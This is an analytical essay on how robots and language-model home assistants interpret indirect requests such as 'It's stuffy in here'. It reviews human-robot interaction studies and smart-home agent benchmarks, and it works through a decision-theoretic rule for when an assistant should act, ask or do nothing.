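Here *U* is the form of the utterance and *C* is the context. *L* is what the robot should believe if it takes the words literally, and *I* is what it should believe about the speaker's intention. *θ* measures how far the utterance threatens the hearer's self-respect or freedom, and the robot uses it when choosing polite words of its own. For "Can you stop?", *L* is that the speaker wants to know whether the robot can stop, and *I* is that she wants it to stop. For "I need you to turn right", *L* is that she wants the robot to believe she needs it to turn right, and *I* is that she wants it to turn right.

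Because the robot records both the literal question and the implied request, it can respond to both. In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot answered "Can you stop?" with "Yes" and stopped. This also helps when the two answers differ. If a busy robot replies to "Could you grab me a glass of water?" with "Yes. Sorry, I am busy", it seems to accept the request and then back out. Briggs and Scheutz have it say "But now" instead of "Sorry", so that the "yes" clearly applies only to whether it is able to get the water.

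The robot uses the rule to infer what the speaker wants, *I*, and then a separate process to decide whether to adopt that as a goal. When the person in the demonstration said "Go straight please", the robot understood the request but refused because it judged the way ahead to be unsafe. The person then told it that the obstacle was not solid, and at the next command it walked forward. An assistant also needs to separate understanding a request from deciding whether it may act on it. The robot's safety check was weak, though, because the robot dropped its objection as soon as the speaker contradicted it.

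A rule for each form works well when the form nearly always has the same purpose. Hints are harder because the same words can serve different purposes. *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, an earlier paper from the same group by Williams, Briggs and colleagues, gives an example. During a search and rescue task, a man called Jim tells a robot, "Commander Z needs a medical kit," which is a strong hint on the scale of directness. The robot's rules offer two interpretations, and the choice depends on rank.

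- If the robot thinks Jim regards it as his subordinate, it puts the probability that he wants it to fetch the kit at between 0.88 and 0.95, and it goes to get one.
- If it thinks Jim regards himself as its subordinate, it concludes that he wants to know where the kits are, and tells him.
- If it cannot tell, the probability that he wants the kit fetched falls to between 0.47 and 0.67, and it asks which he meant.

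Jim's belief about who is in charge matters here, whether or not he is right, just as the remark in the cold car depended on what Jonathan knew about the heater.

The system rejects an interpretation as too uncertain if a measure of its uncertainty exceeds a fixed cut-off. When the estimate is a single probability rather than a range, the robot can act on an interpretation with a probability above about 0.68. This threshold is the same for every action, so the robot needs no more confidence to drive off with the last medical kit than to say where the kits are, although a mistake would be much worse in the first case. The probabilities also depend on rules that the researchers supplied, and the researchers describe the demonstration as a proof of concept rather than an evaluation.

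### What the speaker has to believe

Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues, in *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* (2020), look for general conditions that would make a separate rule for each phrase unnecessary. They build on work from 1980 by Gretchen Brown, and propose that a question such as "Can you do this?" counts as a request for action only if four things are true of the speaker:

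1. She intends the hearer to do it.
2. She believes that he is able to.
3. She believes that he is willing to.
4. She believes that he has an obligation to.

Searle's conditions for a request also include the hearer's ability and the speaker's wish. The main changes are that the speaker only has to believe the hearer is able, and that obligation is now a condition.

The hearer has to infer these beliefs from the task, the roles of the people involved, what has happened so far and what both speaker and hearer can see. For Sarathy and colleagues, a question counts as a real question unless there is evidence against that reading, while treating it as a request requires positive evidence.

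In one example, a person asks a robot, "Can you grab the box?" The two are arranging objects together, the person is in charge, and she has already given six instructions.

1. The sentence is a question, so by default she is asking whether the robot can grab the box.
2. Arranging objects involves grabbing them, so she has a reason to want the box grabbed.
3. She leads, the robot follows, and it is free to help. She probably wants the robot to do the grabbing, so the first condition holds.
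4. She can see that the robot has arms, and she watched it grab a box a few turns ago. Both of them know that it can do this, so the second condition holds.
5. The robot has carried out all her earlier instructions, so she has reason to think it willing. As the leader, she also expects the follower to do as she says. The third and fourth conditions hold.
6. The evidence supports a request, and the robot grabs the box.

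Sarathy and colleagues don't give detailed rules for willingness and obligation. They say only that these rules work like the ones for ability, so the fifth step is a reconstruction. A small change in the facts can reverse the result. If she has just unpacked the robot and doesn't know whether its gripper works, the fourth step fails, and the robot should only answer her question.

Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. Sarathy and colleagues searched more than 15,000 utterances from recordings of people guiding each other through a virtual building, directing a robot and building things in Minecraft. They found only 20 pairs of nearly identical sentences in which one was an indirect request and the other was not. This is some evidence that the usual forms are safe to treat as requests during a shared task, although the number may be low simply because nearly identical sentences are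 uncommon. Their model reads all 20 pairs correctly, but they developed it on those pairs and have not yet tested it on new sentences.

This kind of reasoning is much harder to apply to "It's stuffy in here." The model covers only questions, but under the same burden of proof, a statement would count as a remark until something suggests otherwise. A woman reading on her sofa isn't doing a task that requires an open window, and she hasn't just given six instructions, so the second and third steps provide no reason to treat her words as a request. Treating them as a remark is a sensible default for an assistant that controls motors.

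The fourth condition can also mislead a designer, because it concerns what the speaker believes about the hearer's duties. If the visiting child at the front door believes the assistant has to obey her, all four conditions can hold even though she has no authority over the lock.

### Building, sorting and sanding with a robot

The waiter and the tower robot worked for people who sat and watched, but in *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025), 36 people, most of them students, worked with a robot across a table. The robot was a TIAGo, which has a head, a torso and an arm. In one task, the participant and the robot built a structure out of foam bricks. In another, they sorted nine cubes by texture, which the participant could feel, and by version, which only the robot could read. In the third, the robot held and turned a six-sided block while the participant sanded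 each face. The robot had no information about the goal of any task, so the participant had to explain it and lead the work.

For half the participants, the robot understood indirect requests. For the other half, it answered "Can you move it to here please?" with "Yes, I can do that" and didn't move. It called "Let's move on to the third column" a good suggestion but didn't act on it.

After each task, participants rated the robot and the teamwork. The table shows the study's regression results converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 3 means that the odds of a higher rating were three times as great with the robot that understood indirect requests.

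| Rating | Odds of a higher rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of the teamwork | 2.6 times | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| Sense of working towards a shared goal | 10 times | 2.8 to 36 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 3.0 times | 1.1 to 7.9 |
| Human-likeness | 15 times | 4.0 to 56 |

The direction of all four effects is clear, but with 18 people in each group their sizes are very uncertain. The gain in trust could be large or barely noticeable. All four also measure opinions about the teamwork, and Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the teams finished any faster.

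The interviews help explain the ratings. Participants with the literal robot often thought at first that it had misheard them, so they repeated the same indirect request slowly. Once they understood the problem, they mostly switched to commands, though they sometimes slipped back into indirect requests, and some found rephrasing an effort. One participant still said the robot was capable and reliable, as long as there was something they could say to make it do the task.

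Some of the requests were much less explicit than "Can you". During the sanding, one participant said just "And the last one please", which makes sense only to a hearer who remembers the earlier request to turn the block. Zhang and colleagues noticed that people tended to speak like this when they felt sure the robot shared their understanding of the task. An assistant that understands hints well may therefore get more and vaguer hints.

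Participants also thought indirect requests were poorly suited to some tasks. Those who favoured commands mostly cited clarity, especially for tasks that needed a precise description. Two people said that high-risk tasks call for direct commands, while indirect requests are fine for low-risk tasks and close collaboration. Zhang and colleagues adopt this as a general conclusion. The evidence is weak, because both people had used the literal robot and neither had done anything riskier with it than handle foam bricks and sandpaper. But the view is reasonable, and pilots' fixed phrases for low fuel follow the same principle. However, it is advice for the speaker, and it leaves open what a robot should do when somebody hints at a dangerous action anyway.

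### Rooms where every sentence was an order

All these participants had come to give a robot orders, so hardly any of them had a reason to talk about the task except to request something. A robot that treated every sentence about the task as a request would have done about as well as one that understood people. The same policy would work badly in a living room. If one in five remarks about stuffy air were a request to open the window, an assistant that always opened it would be wrong four times out of five.

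The requests were also easier to interpret than a typical hint. In the waiter study, the robot had prepared replies to eight indirect forms, all of which name the action or the thing wanted, so "I'm thirsty" was not included. Zhang and colleagues did not control how many indirect requests each participant made, and the vaguer requests continued a task the participant had already explained. Neither experiment included complaints that might or might not have been requests.

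In both studies people interpreted the requests for the robot, so the results show how users respond to a robot that understands them, not how well a machine could understand them. Machines were already fairly good at understanding the most common forms of indirect request. *How Not to Order Water from a Robot Waiter*, an IEEE Spectrum article about the 2018 study, reports that Google Assistant counted to 10 when asked "Can you count to 10?" When asked whether it could count to 1,000, it replied that it could but that this would take a very long time, and suggested a smaller number. A product on sale at the time could therefore recognise that a question about its ability was a request, and still decline to carry it out.

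Mistakes would have done very little harm in any of these experiments. The waiter carried cards instead of food, the towers were made of empty cans, and anyone could lift a misplaced foam brick off the pile. Zhang and colleagues also limited where the arm could move and had an experimenter sit beside an emergency button. The arm moved slowly enough that when one participant began a request and then said "Oh, actually. Wait", the operator had time to stop it halfway. A door lock usually moves too quickly to be stopped this way.

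Zhang and colleagues describe their experiment as free of robot errors, so their participants gained trust in a robot that acted on indirect requests and was almost always right. In the interviews, one participant thought a more human-like robot would raise people's expectations and make its errors more frustrating. Others thought they would forgive its errors more readily, as they would a human colleague's. Finding out which is true would require running the experiment with a robot that sometimes moves when nobody has asked it to.

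## Language models given complaints: hint-reading tests and simulated homes

People interpreted the requests on behalf of the robot waiter and the robot at the tool table. In recent research on home assistants, a large language model interprets them instead. Many of these models accept pictures and sound as well as text. To test how models handle hints, researchers sometimes only have a model choose what a speaker meant. In other tests, they connect the model to a simulated home, where it can look up sensor readings and operate devices, and check the state of the home afterward. Researchers call a model connected to tools like this an agent.

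### Choosing what a speaker meant

READI, the test that Kim and colleagues built on the scale of directness, is of the first kind. Each item shows a picture and a sentence that someone in it says, and the model picks one of four interpretations, so guessing would give a score of 0.25. In one Korean item, the sentence is "I think that spot over there is empty." The speaker may be stating that a space is free, scolding the driver for missing it, telling someone to run and hold it, or suggesting that the driver park there. The last answer is correct. The wrong options in READI include literal readings and readings that suit the scene but miss the speaker's purpose.

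Kim and colleagues tested eight models on READI, which has 57 Korean items and 45 English ones. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and the Korean model HyperCLOVA), and five were small open models.

| Level | English, all models | English, commercial | Korean, all models | Korean, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally indirect | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Strong hint | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
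| Mild hint | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In English, the models did well until the hints were mild, when their average score fell by almost half. In Korean, the score had already dropped at strong hints. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the Korean errors to missing cultural knowledge, such as knowledge of Korean food or of differences between generations.

Comparisons between individual models rest on very few questions. The English scores are consistent with 15 questions per level, so Gemini 3's 0.87 on mild hints means 13 correct answers, and the 0.53 that GPT-5.2 and HyperCLOVA each scored means 8. The commercial average of 0.64 doesn't describe any of the three models well.

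To check whether the pictures mattered, Kim and colleagues paired each sentence with a picture from another item. Most models did worse. On the English items, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.80 and GPT-5.2's from 0.82 to 0.73. They conclude that models cannot reliably infer the intention without the right picture. The drop shows that the right picture helps, but Gemini 3 still answered four out of five questions correctly with the wrong one, so many of the answers must be guessable from the sentence and the four options alone. A home assistant has no list of options to choose from, so it may find the same hints harder to interpret.

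Kim and colleagues describe the types of error but do not count them. Often a model took the sentence as a plain statement and ignored what the picture showed, such as a cluttered room or a troubled face. Sometimes it read a complicated hidden meaning into a simple sentence. In a home, the first kind of error would lead to missed requests and the second to mistaken actions. READI is poorly suited to measuring the second kind because every item is a request, so a model that always rejected the literal option would never lose a point for it.

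### A sticky living room

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, tested how agents respond to complaints. Each room in their simulated home has a temperature, humidity, light level and air quality, and the simulator updates these ten times a second according to which devices are running. The agent has to look the values up. Of the 600 tasks, 50 are complaints that the agent can do something about, such as "It feels too sticky here in the living room." The agent should treat this as a request for drier air, check the humidity and the available devices, and turn on a dehumidifier.

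The simulator then checks that the agent looked up which devices are in the room, so that a lucky guess does not count, and that the humidity went down. Checking only the direction of change suits complaints, since the speaker did not name a device or a number. As described, though, this test would also pass an agent that dried the air far too much.

GPT-5.1 succeeded on 80 per cent of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 66 per cent and GPT-4.1 on 44 per cent. When the user named the device and the setting, GPT-5.1 scored 86 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 84 per cent. GPT-4.1's 40-point gap is partly due to timing, because it set lights to change brightness gradually over two or three seconds and the simulator checked the room before they had finished. With a three-second wait, its score on complaints rose from 44 to 62 per cent.

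GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-4.1, but it was also slower. It took an average of 109 seconds to deal with a complaint, long enough for the speaker to open a window herself, while GPT-4.1 took 24.

Seo and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1's 28 failures by cause. In 20 of them, it chose the wrong device or command, or skipped a step such as switching a device on before changing its settings. It misjudged the speaker's goal in only three. This suggests that GPT-4.1 had much more trouble operating the device than working out what would relieve the discomfort. But Seo and colleagues had decided in advance that each speaker wanted relief, and their example of a misjudged goal is an agent that takes no action.

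Seo and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 ask the user questions, with a second language model playing the user. Its score rose only from 44 to 50 per cent. Although its instructions encouraged it to ask when it was unsure, it did so in just 10 of the 28 failed tasks. Seo and colleagues think it did not recognise when a situation was ambiguous. They may be right, but most of its failures were errors in operating devices, which asking the user what she wants does little to prevent.

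Another 50 complaints describe problems that no device can fix. For example, a user says the living room feels like a sauna when every cooling device is already at its highest setting. The agent should explain this, and a separate language model judges the explanation. The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 56 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 failed 28 of these tasks, and in 23 of those it identified the problem but responded badly. In one example, the kitchen was cold and had no heat pump, so the agent operated the one in the living room. This would not help the person who was cold, and it might annoy anyone in the living room.

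### Execute or ask

A second test gives agents an explicit choice between acting and asking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SMH-Bench*, wrote 1,100 tasks for simulated homes with up to 135 devices. They class 150 of them as ambiguous, in three groups of 50:

- complaints, such as "The room is too dark" or "the dining room feels like a steamer"
- announcements, such as "I am going to rest for a while"
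- incomplete orders, such as "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", which leaves out the time.

The scores on ambiguous tasks therefore cover much more than complaints.

The instructions tell the agent to act directly if it can infer a single device, function and setting from the context. If several interpretations are reasonable, or something essential is missing, it should ask a clarifying question. In an example included in the instructions, a user says the living room is a little hot. The room has a fan and an air conditioner, so the agent asks which one the user wants to adjust.

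If the agent should act, the simulator scores it by comparing the final state of the home with the intended one, and any change to an unrelated device counts as a failure. If the agent should ask, GPT-5 judges whether its question was reasonable and necessary. In a sample of 200, GPT-5's judgements matched those of human experts 98 per cent of the time.

Thirteen models took the test in two settings. In the first, the model received a full description of the home and had to answer in one go. In the second, it started with only a list of rooms and devices, and used tools to look up the rest and operate the devices. The table gives success rates on the ambiguous tasks for five of the models.

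| Model | One answer, full description | Step by step, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.7% | 52.0% |

Twelve of the 13 models did better with tools. GLM-5 improved most, by 34 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 30. Even without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the state of every device, so a lack of information about the home doesn't explain its lower score there. With tools, it could look up one thing at a time, see the result of each action and correct its mistakes.

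The results by home size support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 points in small homes, which average five or six devices, and over 40 in the larger ones, where the full description is long and mostly irrelevant. The answer format probably mattered too. The first setting required strictly formatted code, and failed calls to the model and unreadable output made up 23 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors there across all 1,100 tasks. The error list for the second setting has no such category.

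*SMH-Bench* also counts how often four models acted when they should have asked, and the reverse. These counts cover all task types in the first setting.

| Model | Acted instead of asking | Asked instead of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 85 |

The test scores acting too soon and asking too much as equally bad, but the people in the house would not weigh them equally. The simulated homes contain smart locks and ovens, yet an agent loses one task whether it wrongly opens a lock or wrongly dims a lamp. A household with motorised locks might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4, which tends to ask too much, over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tends to act too soon.

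### Why a unique solution is not enough

The rule in *SMH-Bench* works well for incomplete orders. Someone who says "Turn on the light" in a room with one lamp wants that lamp on, and asking which one would be silly. With a complaint, it is less clear that she wants anything. The chance that someone who says "It's stuffy in here" wants the window open is

*P*(window) = *P*(request) × *P*(window, if it is a request).

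The rule concerns only the second factor. If the window is the only thing in the room that the assistant can operate, there is a single solution, and the assistant treats the second factor as 1. If three in ten such remarks are requests, the first factor is 0.3, so the chance that she wants the window open is at most 0.3. An assistant following the rule would still open it.

Suppose the household then buys a fan. The next time she says "It's stuffy in here", there are two solutions, so the assistant asks which one she wants, even though her words and wishes haven't changed. An assistant that follows the rule acts most readily on complaints in homes with few devices.

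Even the second factor is rarely 1, because she might want something that isn't on the assistant's list of devices. She could be asking her partner to open the door or to come outside with her.

The rule is defensible if she says the assistant's name first, as many voice assistants require before they respond. She is then very likely to want something from the assistant, and the first factor may be close to 1. But the complaints quoted from the test do not include a name, and a remark without one could just as well be meant for someone else in the room.

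*SMH-Bench*'s scoring of questions makes the problem worse. Its instructions to GPT-5 give "What do you want to do?" as an example of a question that should fail for being too broad. For a remark about the air, the most useful question may be "Would you like me to do anything about that?", which asks about the first factor but is close to the failing example. "The fan or the air conditioner?" would pass, although it assumes she wants one of them.

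Designers of working systems make the same assumption. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on a small language model inside the home and sorts what people say into three categories. "Turn on bedroom light" is a direct command. "The room is too hot" is an indirect command, which the assistant can resolve from the devices available. "I want to relax" is ambiguous, because different people would want different things. As the paper describes it, the assistant asks for confirmation only in the ambiguous cases. It therefore checks when it is unsure which action the speaker wants, but treats a complaint about the heat as a command from the start.

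### "My room is too dark"

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) makes the situation more realistic by giving agents a picture or video of the room and a recording of the speech and other sounds in it. The test has 1,360 artificial scenes and 272 that people acted out in real rooms. In 192 of these 1,632 tasks, the user describes a problem or a wish without saying what to do. The user names the room in half of them. In the other half, she says something like "My room is too dark", often from a different room, so the agent has to recognise her face or voice, look up which room is hers and find a device there that would help.

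Agents receive two scores, grounding accuracy and goal accuracy. Before finishing, an agent must state which device the request concerns. Grounding accuracy is the share of tasks in which it names the right device. Goal accuracy is the share in which it also does the right thing, which the simulator checks from the final state of the home. When no device can help, the agent should say so, and a language model judges the reply.

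| Model | Complaints and wishes: device | Complaints and wishes: goal | Explicit commands: device | Explicit commands: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 60.9% | 89.4% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 56.8% | 83.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 63.0% | 49.5% | 85.4% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 41.7% | 77.9% | 59.2% |

All four models were much worse at finding the right device when the user had not said what to do. The comparison is not quite fair, because every type of request was harder when it depended on who was speaking, and this was the case for half of the complaints and wishes but a smaller share of the commands. Across all the tasks that depended on the speaker, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right device 72 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Even people achieved the goal in only 80 per cent of these tasks, compared with 57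 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Jung and colleagues examined these failures in four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In many of the failures, the agent had never looked up anything about the people in the household. It then usually concluded that no device fitted, or chose one in the room where the speaker was. The second mistake matters more in a real home. If a boy in the living room said that his bedroom was too dark, the living-room lights would change for everyone there.

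Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro separate tools for recognising faces, voices and pointing gestures, with guidance on when to use them, raised its goal accuracy on complaints and wishes from 57 to 66 per cent. The agent uses the speaker's identity only to work out which room the speaker means by "mine". The test does not cover whether that person may control the devices there.

### Newer models and repeated complaints

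Most of the models in these tests, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have since been replaced by newer ones, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. But gains between generations can be small. On complaints and wishes, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by only four points in goal accuracy. The most recent model Jung and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash from September 2026, did worse than both.

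A success rate also does not show how consistent an agent is, which matters at home because people say much the same things every evening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 91.3 per cent of the ambiguous tasks. If each evening's result were independent of the last, an agent with that success rate would get through a week of daily complaints without a mistake only about half the time (0.913⁷ = 0.53). If it instead failed on the same sentences every time, most households would never notice a problem, and a few would have one every evening. A test for home assistants could check for consistency by repeating "It's stuffy in here" several times and then trying a rewording such as "Bit stuffy, isn't it?"

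### No credit for leaving a complaint alone

None of these tests includes a complaint that the assistant should leave alone because the speaker wants nothing done.

| Test | What it assumes about the speaker | When not acting can be right |
|---|---|---|
| READI (Kim and colleagues) | She is making a request | The test involves no actions, and a purely literal reading is wrong |
| SimuHome (Seo and colleagues) | She wants the room to change | No device can help |
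| *SMH-Bench* | She wants a particular result | The agent needs to ask first, no device fits, or the home is already as she wants it |
| OmniSmartHome (Jung and colleagues) | She wants a particular result | No device can help |

The gap comes from how researchers write the tasks. Seo and colleagues first chose a goal, such as lower humidity in the living room, and then had a language model write something a person with that goal might say. Two graduate students checked that the words matched the goal. For its ambiguous tasks, *SMH-Bench* likewise starts from a plausible target and has a model write a sentence that leaves part of it out. This is a sensible way to get tasks with a definite right answer, but it shows only what people might say when they want drier air. An assistant instead hears the words and must judge whether the speaker wants anything.

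Suppose a share *s* of complaints are requests. An agent handles a share *a* of those requests correctly, and leaves alone a share *b* of the complaints that are only remarks. Its share of correct responses to all complaints is then

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

The tests in simulated homes estimate *a* but not *b* or *s*. If *a* is 0.9 and half of all complaints are requests, the agent could respond correctly to between 45 per cent of complaints (if it always acts) and 95 per cent (if it leaves every remark alone). Two agents with the same test score could therefore behave very differently in a living room, and a newer model's higher score would not show how often it acts on mere remarks.

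The gap may also affect how models learn. Seo and colleagues trained two models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1, and the smaller one's score on complaints rose from 12 to 22 per cent. The runs covered the same types of task as the test, so none included a complaint that needed no response. A developer who keeps training a model to do better on such tests will reward it for acting on complaints and never for ignoring one. The model would probably become too ready to act, although none of these studies tested this.

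A better home test could follow Trott and Bergen's experiments on people, in which stories about a cold car used the same remark in two situations that differed only in what the speaker knew. In one version of the home test, a woman sits down to work, says the assistant's name and adds, "It's stuffy in here." In the other, she says the same words to a friend on the phone while putting on her coat. An agent that opens the window in both versions, or in neither, has not understood the difference.

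The right answers would need to come from people who read or watched the scenes. Since people disagree about mild hints even when they have plenty of time, the test should record the share of people who took the hint in each scene as a request, not just the majority view. It should also report missed requests and mistaken actions separately, and record which device the agent used each time.

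## LookOut's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing, applied to a home

Suppose researchers had recorded how often people mean a given remark as a request, and an assistant could use those records to estimate a 0.6 probability that a woman who says "It's cold in here" wants the heater on. The assistant would still need a rule for deciding whether to turn it on, ask her or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out such a rule for LookOut, a calendar assistant built at Microsoft Research.

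### A calendar assistant that guessed

LookOut worked inside Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want her calendar or a new appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of which were about scheduling. A message that mentions lunch next week is a little like a hint, because the user may want her calendar even though she hasn't asked the software for anything.

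LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether she wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled one in, depending on the probability that she wanted one. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and she could answer "sure" or "go away". If she ignored it, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before disappearing when the probability was high or when it heard her say "hmm".

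Most of LookOut's mistakes did little harm, because it left the appointment on the screen for the user to correct and save. If it could not work out the day and time, it displayed a suitable week of the calendar instead of guessing. Horvitz reports no trial comparing the rule with a simpler one, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

### Where the lines cross

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, given everything the software has observed. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is

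*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, not wanted),

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Plotted against *p*, each gives a straight line.

At *p* = 0 the user certainly doesn't want the action, so the line for doing nothing is highest, the line for asking is slightly lower because the question is needless, and the line for acting is usually lowest. At *p* = 1 the order is reversed. The software should choose the option whose line is highest at the current value of *p*.

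If the line for asking passes above the point where the other two lines cross, it crosses each of them at a different probability. The software should do nothing below the lower probability, ask between the two, and act above the higher one. If the line for asking passes below the point where the other two cross, asking is never the best choice, and the software should switch straight from doing nothing to acting. In either case, the action threshold is the probability above which acting is best.

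Horvitz points out that the thresholds change with the situation. The action threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted calendar window is worse then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if LookOut fails to help.

### The rule in terms of losses

For a home, it is easier to use losses than utilities. Only the differences between utilities affect the choice, so the best outcome in each column below can have a loss of zero.

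| | She wants the action | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *W* |
| Ask | *k* + *D* | *k* |
| Do nothing | *M* | 0 |

*W* is the loss from a mistaken action, which is large mainly when the action is hard to undo. *M* is the loss from a missed request, and *k* is the nuisance of a question, which depends partly on how the assistant words it. *D* is the extra loss from the delay when the assistant asks about something she did want. The table assumes that she answers correctly and that the assistant does what she says.

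The expected losses are (1 − *p*)*W* for acting, *k* + *pD* for asking and *pM* for doing nothing. Comparing them in pairs gives three conditions.

- Acting beats asking when (1 − *p*)*W* < *k* + *pD*, which means *p* > (*W* − *k*)/(*W* + *D*).
- Asking beats doing nothing when *k* + *pD* < *pM*, which means *p* > *k*/(*M* − *D*), provided that *M* is larger than *D*.
- Acting beats doing nothing when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which means *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

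Asking is the best choice for some values of *p* only if *k* is less than *W*(*M* − *D*)/(*W* + *M*). Otherwise, the trouble of asking outweighs the mistakes it would prevent.

The probability *p* refers to one particular action, so it accounts for the chance that the speaker wants a different device or wants nothing. When the assistant can hear several people, *p* must also account for whether the speaker was addressing it and had the right to ask, as Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) argue for voice agents in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*.

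### Five household actions

The losses in this table are invented. One unit is the nuisance of a single question, so *k* = 1 throughout.

| Action | *W* | *M* | *D* | Ask from | Act from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Never | 0.43 |
| Turn on the heater | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Turn on the oven | 200 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Unlock the front door | 2,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9995 |
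| Call the emergency services | 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |

If *p* is 0.6 for the heater, the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for acting, 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for doing nothing and 1 for asking, so the assistant should ask.

Being asked about the lamp is nearly as annoying as having it turned on by mistake. When someone says "I can hardly see this page", the assistant should turn the lamp on if *p* is above 0.43 and otherwise do nothing. When someone says "I could eat that lasagne now", the assistant should ask whether to turn on the oven unless *p* is below 0.1.

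The assistant has to be so sure before unlocking the front door that even the command "Unlock the front door" may not be enough, since it could have misheard the words or mistaken who was speaking. Under the rule, it should then ask for confirmation, even though the command is clear.

By contrast, if someone says "It's hard to breathe in here", the assistant should make an emergency call even when there is only a one in fifty chance that she needs help, because asking first could delay help she needs immediately.

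### Which conclusions survive other numbers

Only the ratios between the losses affect the decision. The next table shows how far the action threshold moves if each loss, including *k*, can range from half to twice the value given above.

| Action | Act from, with the losses above | Range of the threshold | Is asking ever best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.83 | With some of these losses |
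| Heater | 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.94 | With some of these losses |
| Oven | 0.995 | 0.98 to 0.999 | With all of them |
| Front door | 0.9995 | 0.998 to 0.9999 | With all of them |
| Emergency call | 0.019 | 0.004 to 0.073 | With all of them |

The advice about the lamp and the heater depends on the values chosen. If the penalty for asking about the lamp is 0.5 instead of 1, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.67. If the penalty for asking about the heater is 2, asking is no longer worthwhile at any probability. People differ in how much questions annoy them, so it makes sense to let users adjust the thresholds for asking and acting.

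The advice about the oven and the door still holds, because no hint is likely to justify a *p* of 0.98. Trott and Bergen's participants often disagreed about whether a hint was a request, even though they had read the whole story. The advice changes little even for a user who hates questions, because however large *k* is, the action threshold cannot fall below *W*/(*W* + *M*), the point where acting beats doing nothing. That is 0.95 for the oven and 0.995 for the door. If the user finds questions unbearable, the assistant should mostly leave the door locked and let people unlock it themselves.

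For the emergency call, the assistant should never ignore the remark, because asking is better than doing nothing at almost any probability, whatever the value of *W*. The low threshold for calling without asking first is less certain, because it depends on *D* being much larger than *W*. If the speaker could answer immediately at no loss, *D* would be 0 and the threshold would rise to 0.95. The threshold would also rise if *W* included the trouble a false alarm causes for the emergency services. With *W* = 500 and the original delay, the assistant should call without asking only if the probability is above 0.33.

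The user may also not answer a question. Suppose she answers with probability *q*, and the assistant does nothing if she doesn't. A wanted action then goes undone with probability 1 − *q*, which has the same effect on the formulas as setting *D* to (1 − *q*)*M*. With a *q* of 0.8, the heater's action threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.63, while the oven's falls only from 0.995 to 0.985. Latif and colleagues, using a slightly different formula, also find that unreliable questions lower the threshold but leave it close to 1 for actions that would do great harm if unwanted. Someone who has collapsed cannot answer, so asking her a question and not following up is worse than doing nothing.

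When a mistake is only moderately bad, whether to ask depends heavily on how burdensome the question is. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out when a simulated robot that has failed at a task should try its own repair and when it should ask a person what went wrong. A wrong repair carries a penalty of 10 units, and the person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the robot should trust its own diagnosis only when it is at least 82 per cent likely to be right. That threshold falls to 59 per cent when the penalty for asking is 3 units and 24 per cent when it is 6, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

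### Who sets the losses

LookOut came with default utilities, and users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that a threshold chosen directly still implies a set of utilities. A household can use this to check its own settings. If it lets the assistant unlock the door at a *p* of 0.9, then with *k* = 1 and *D* = 0 it has implied that *W* is 10, which means the household would accept one wrongly opened door to avoid ten needless questions. Few people would agree to that trade if someone described it to them this way, and a designer could ask them about the trade instead of asking for a probability.

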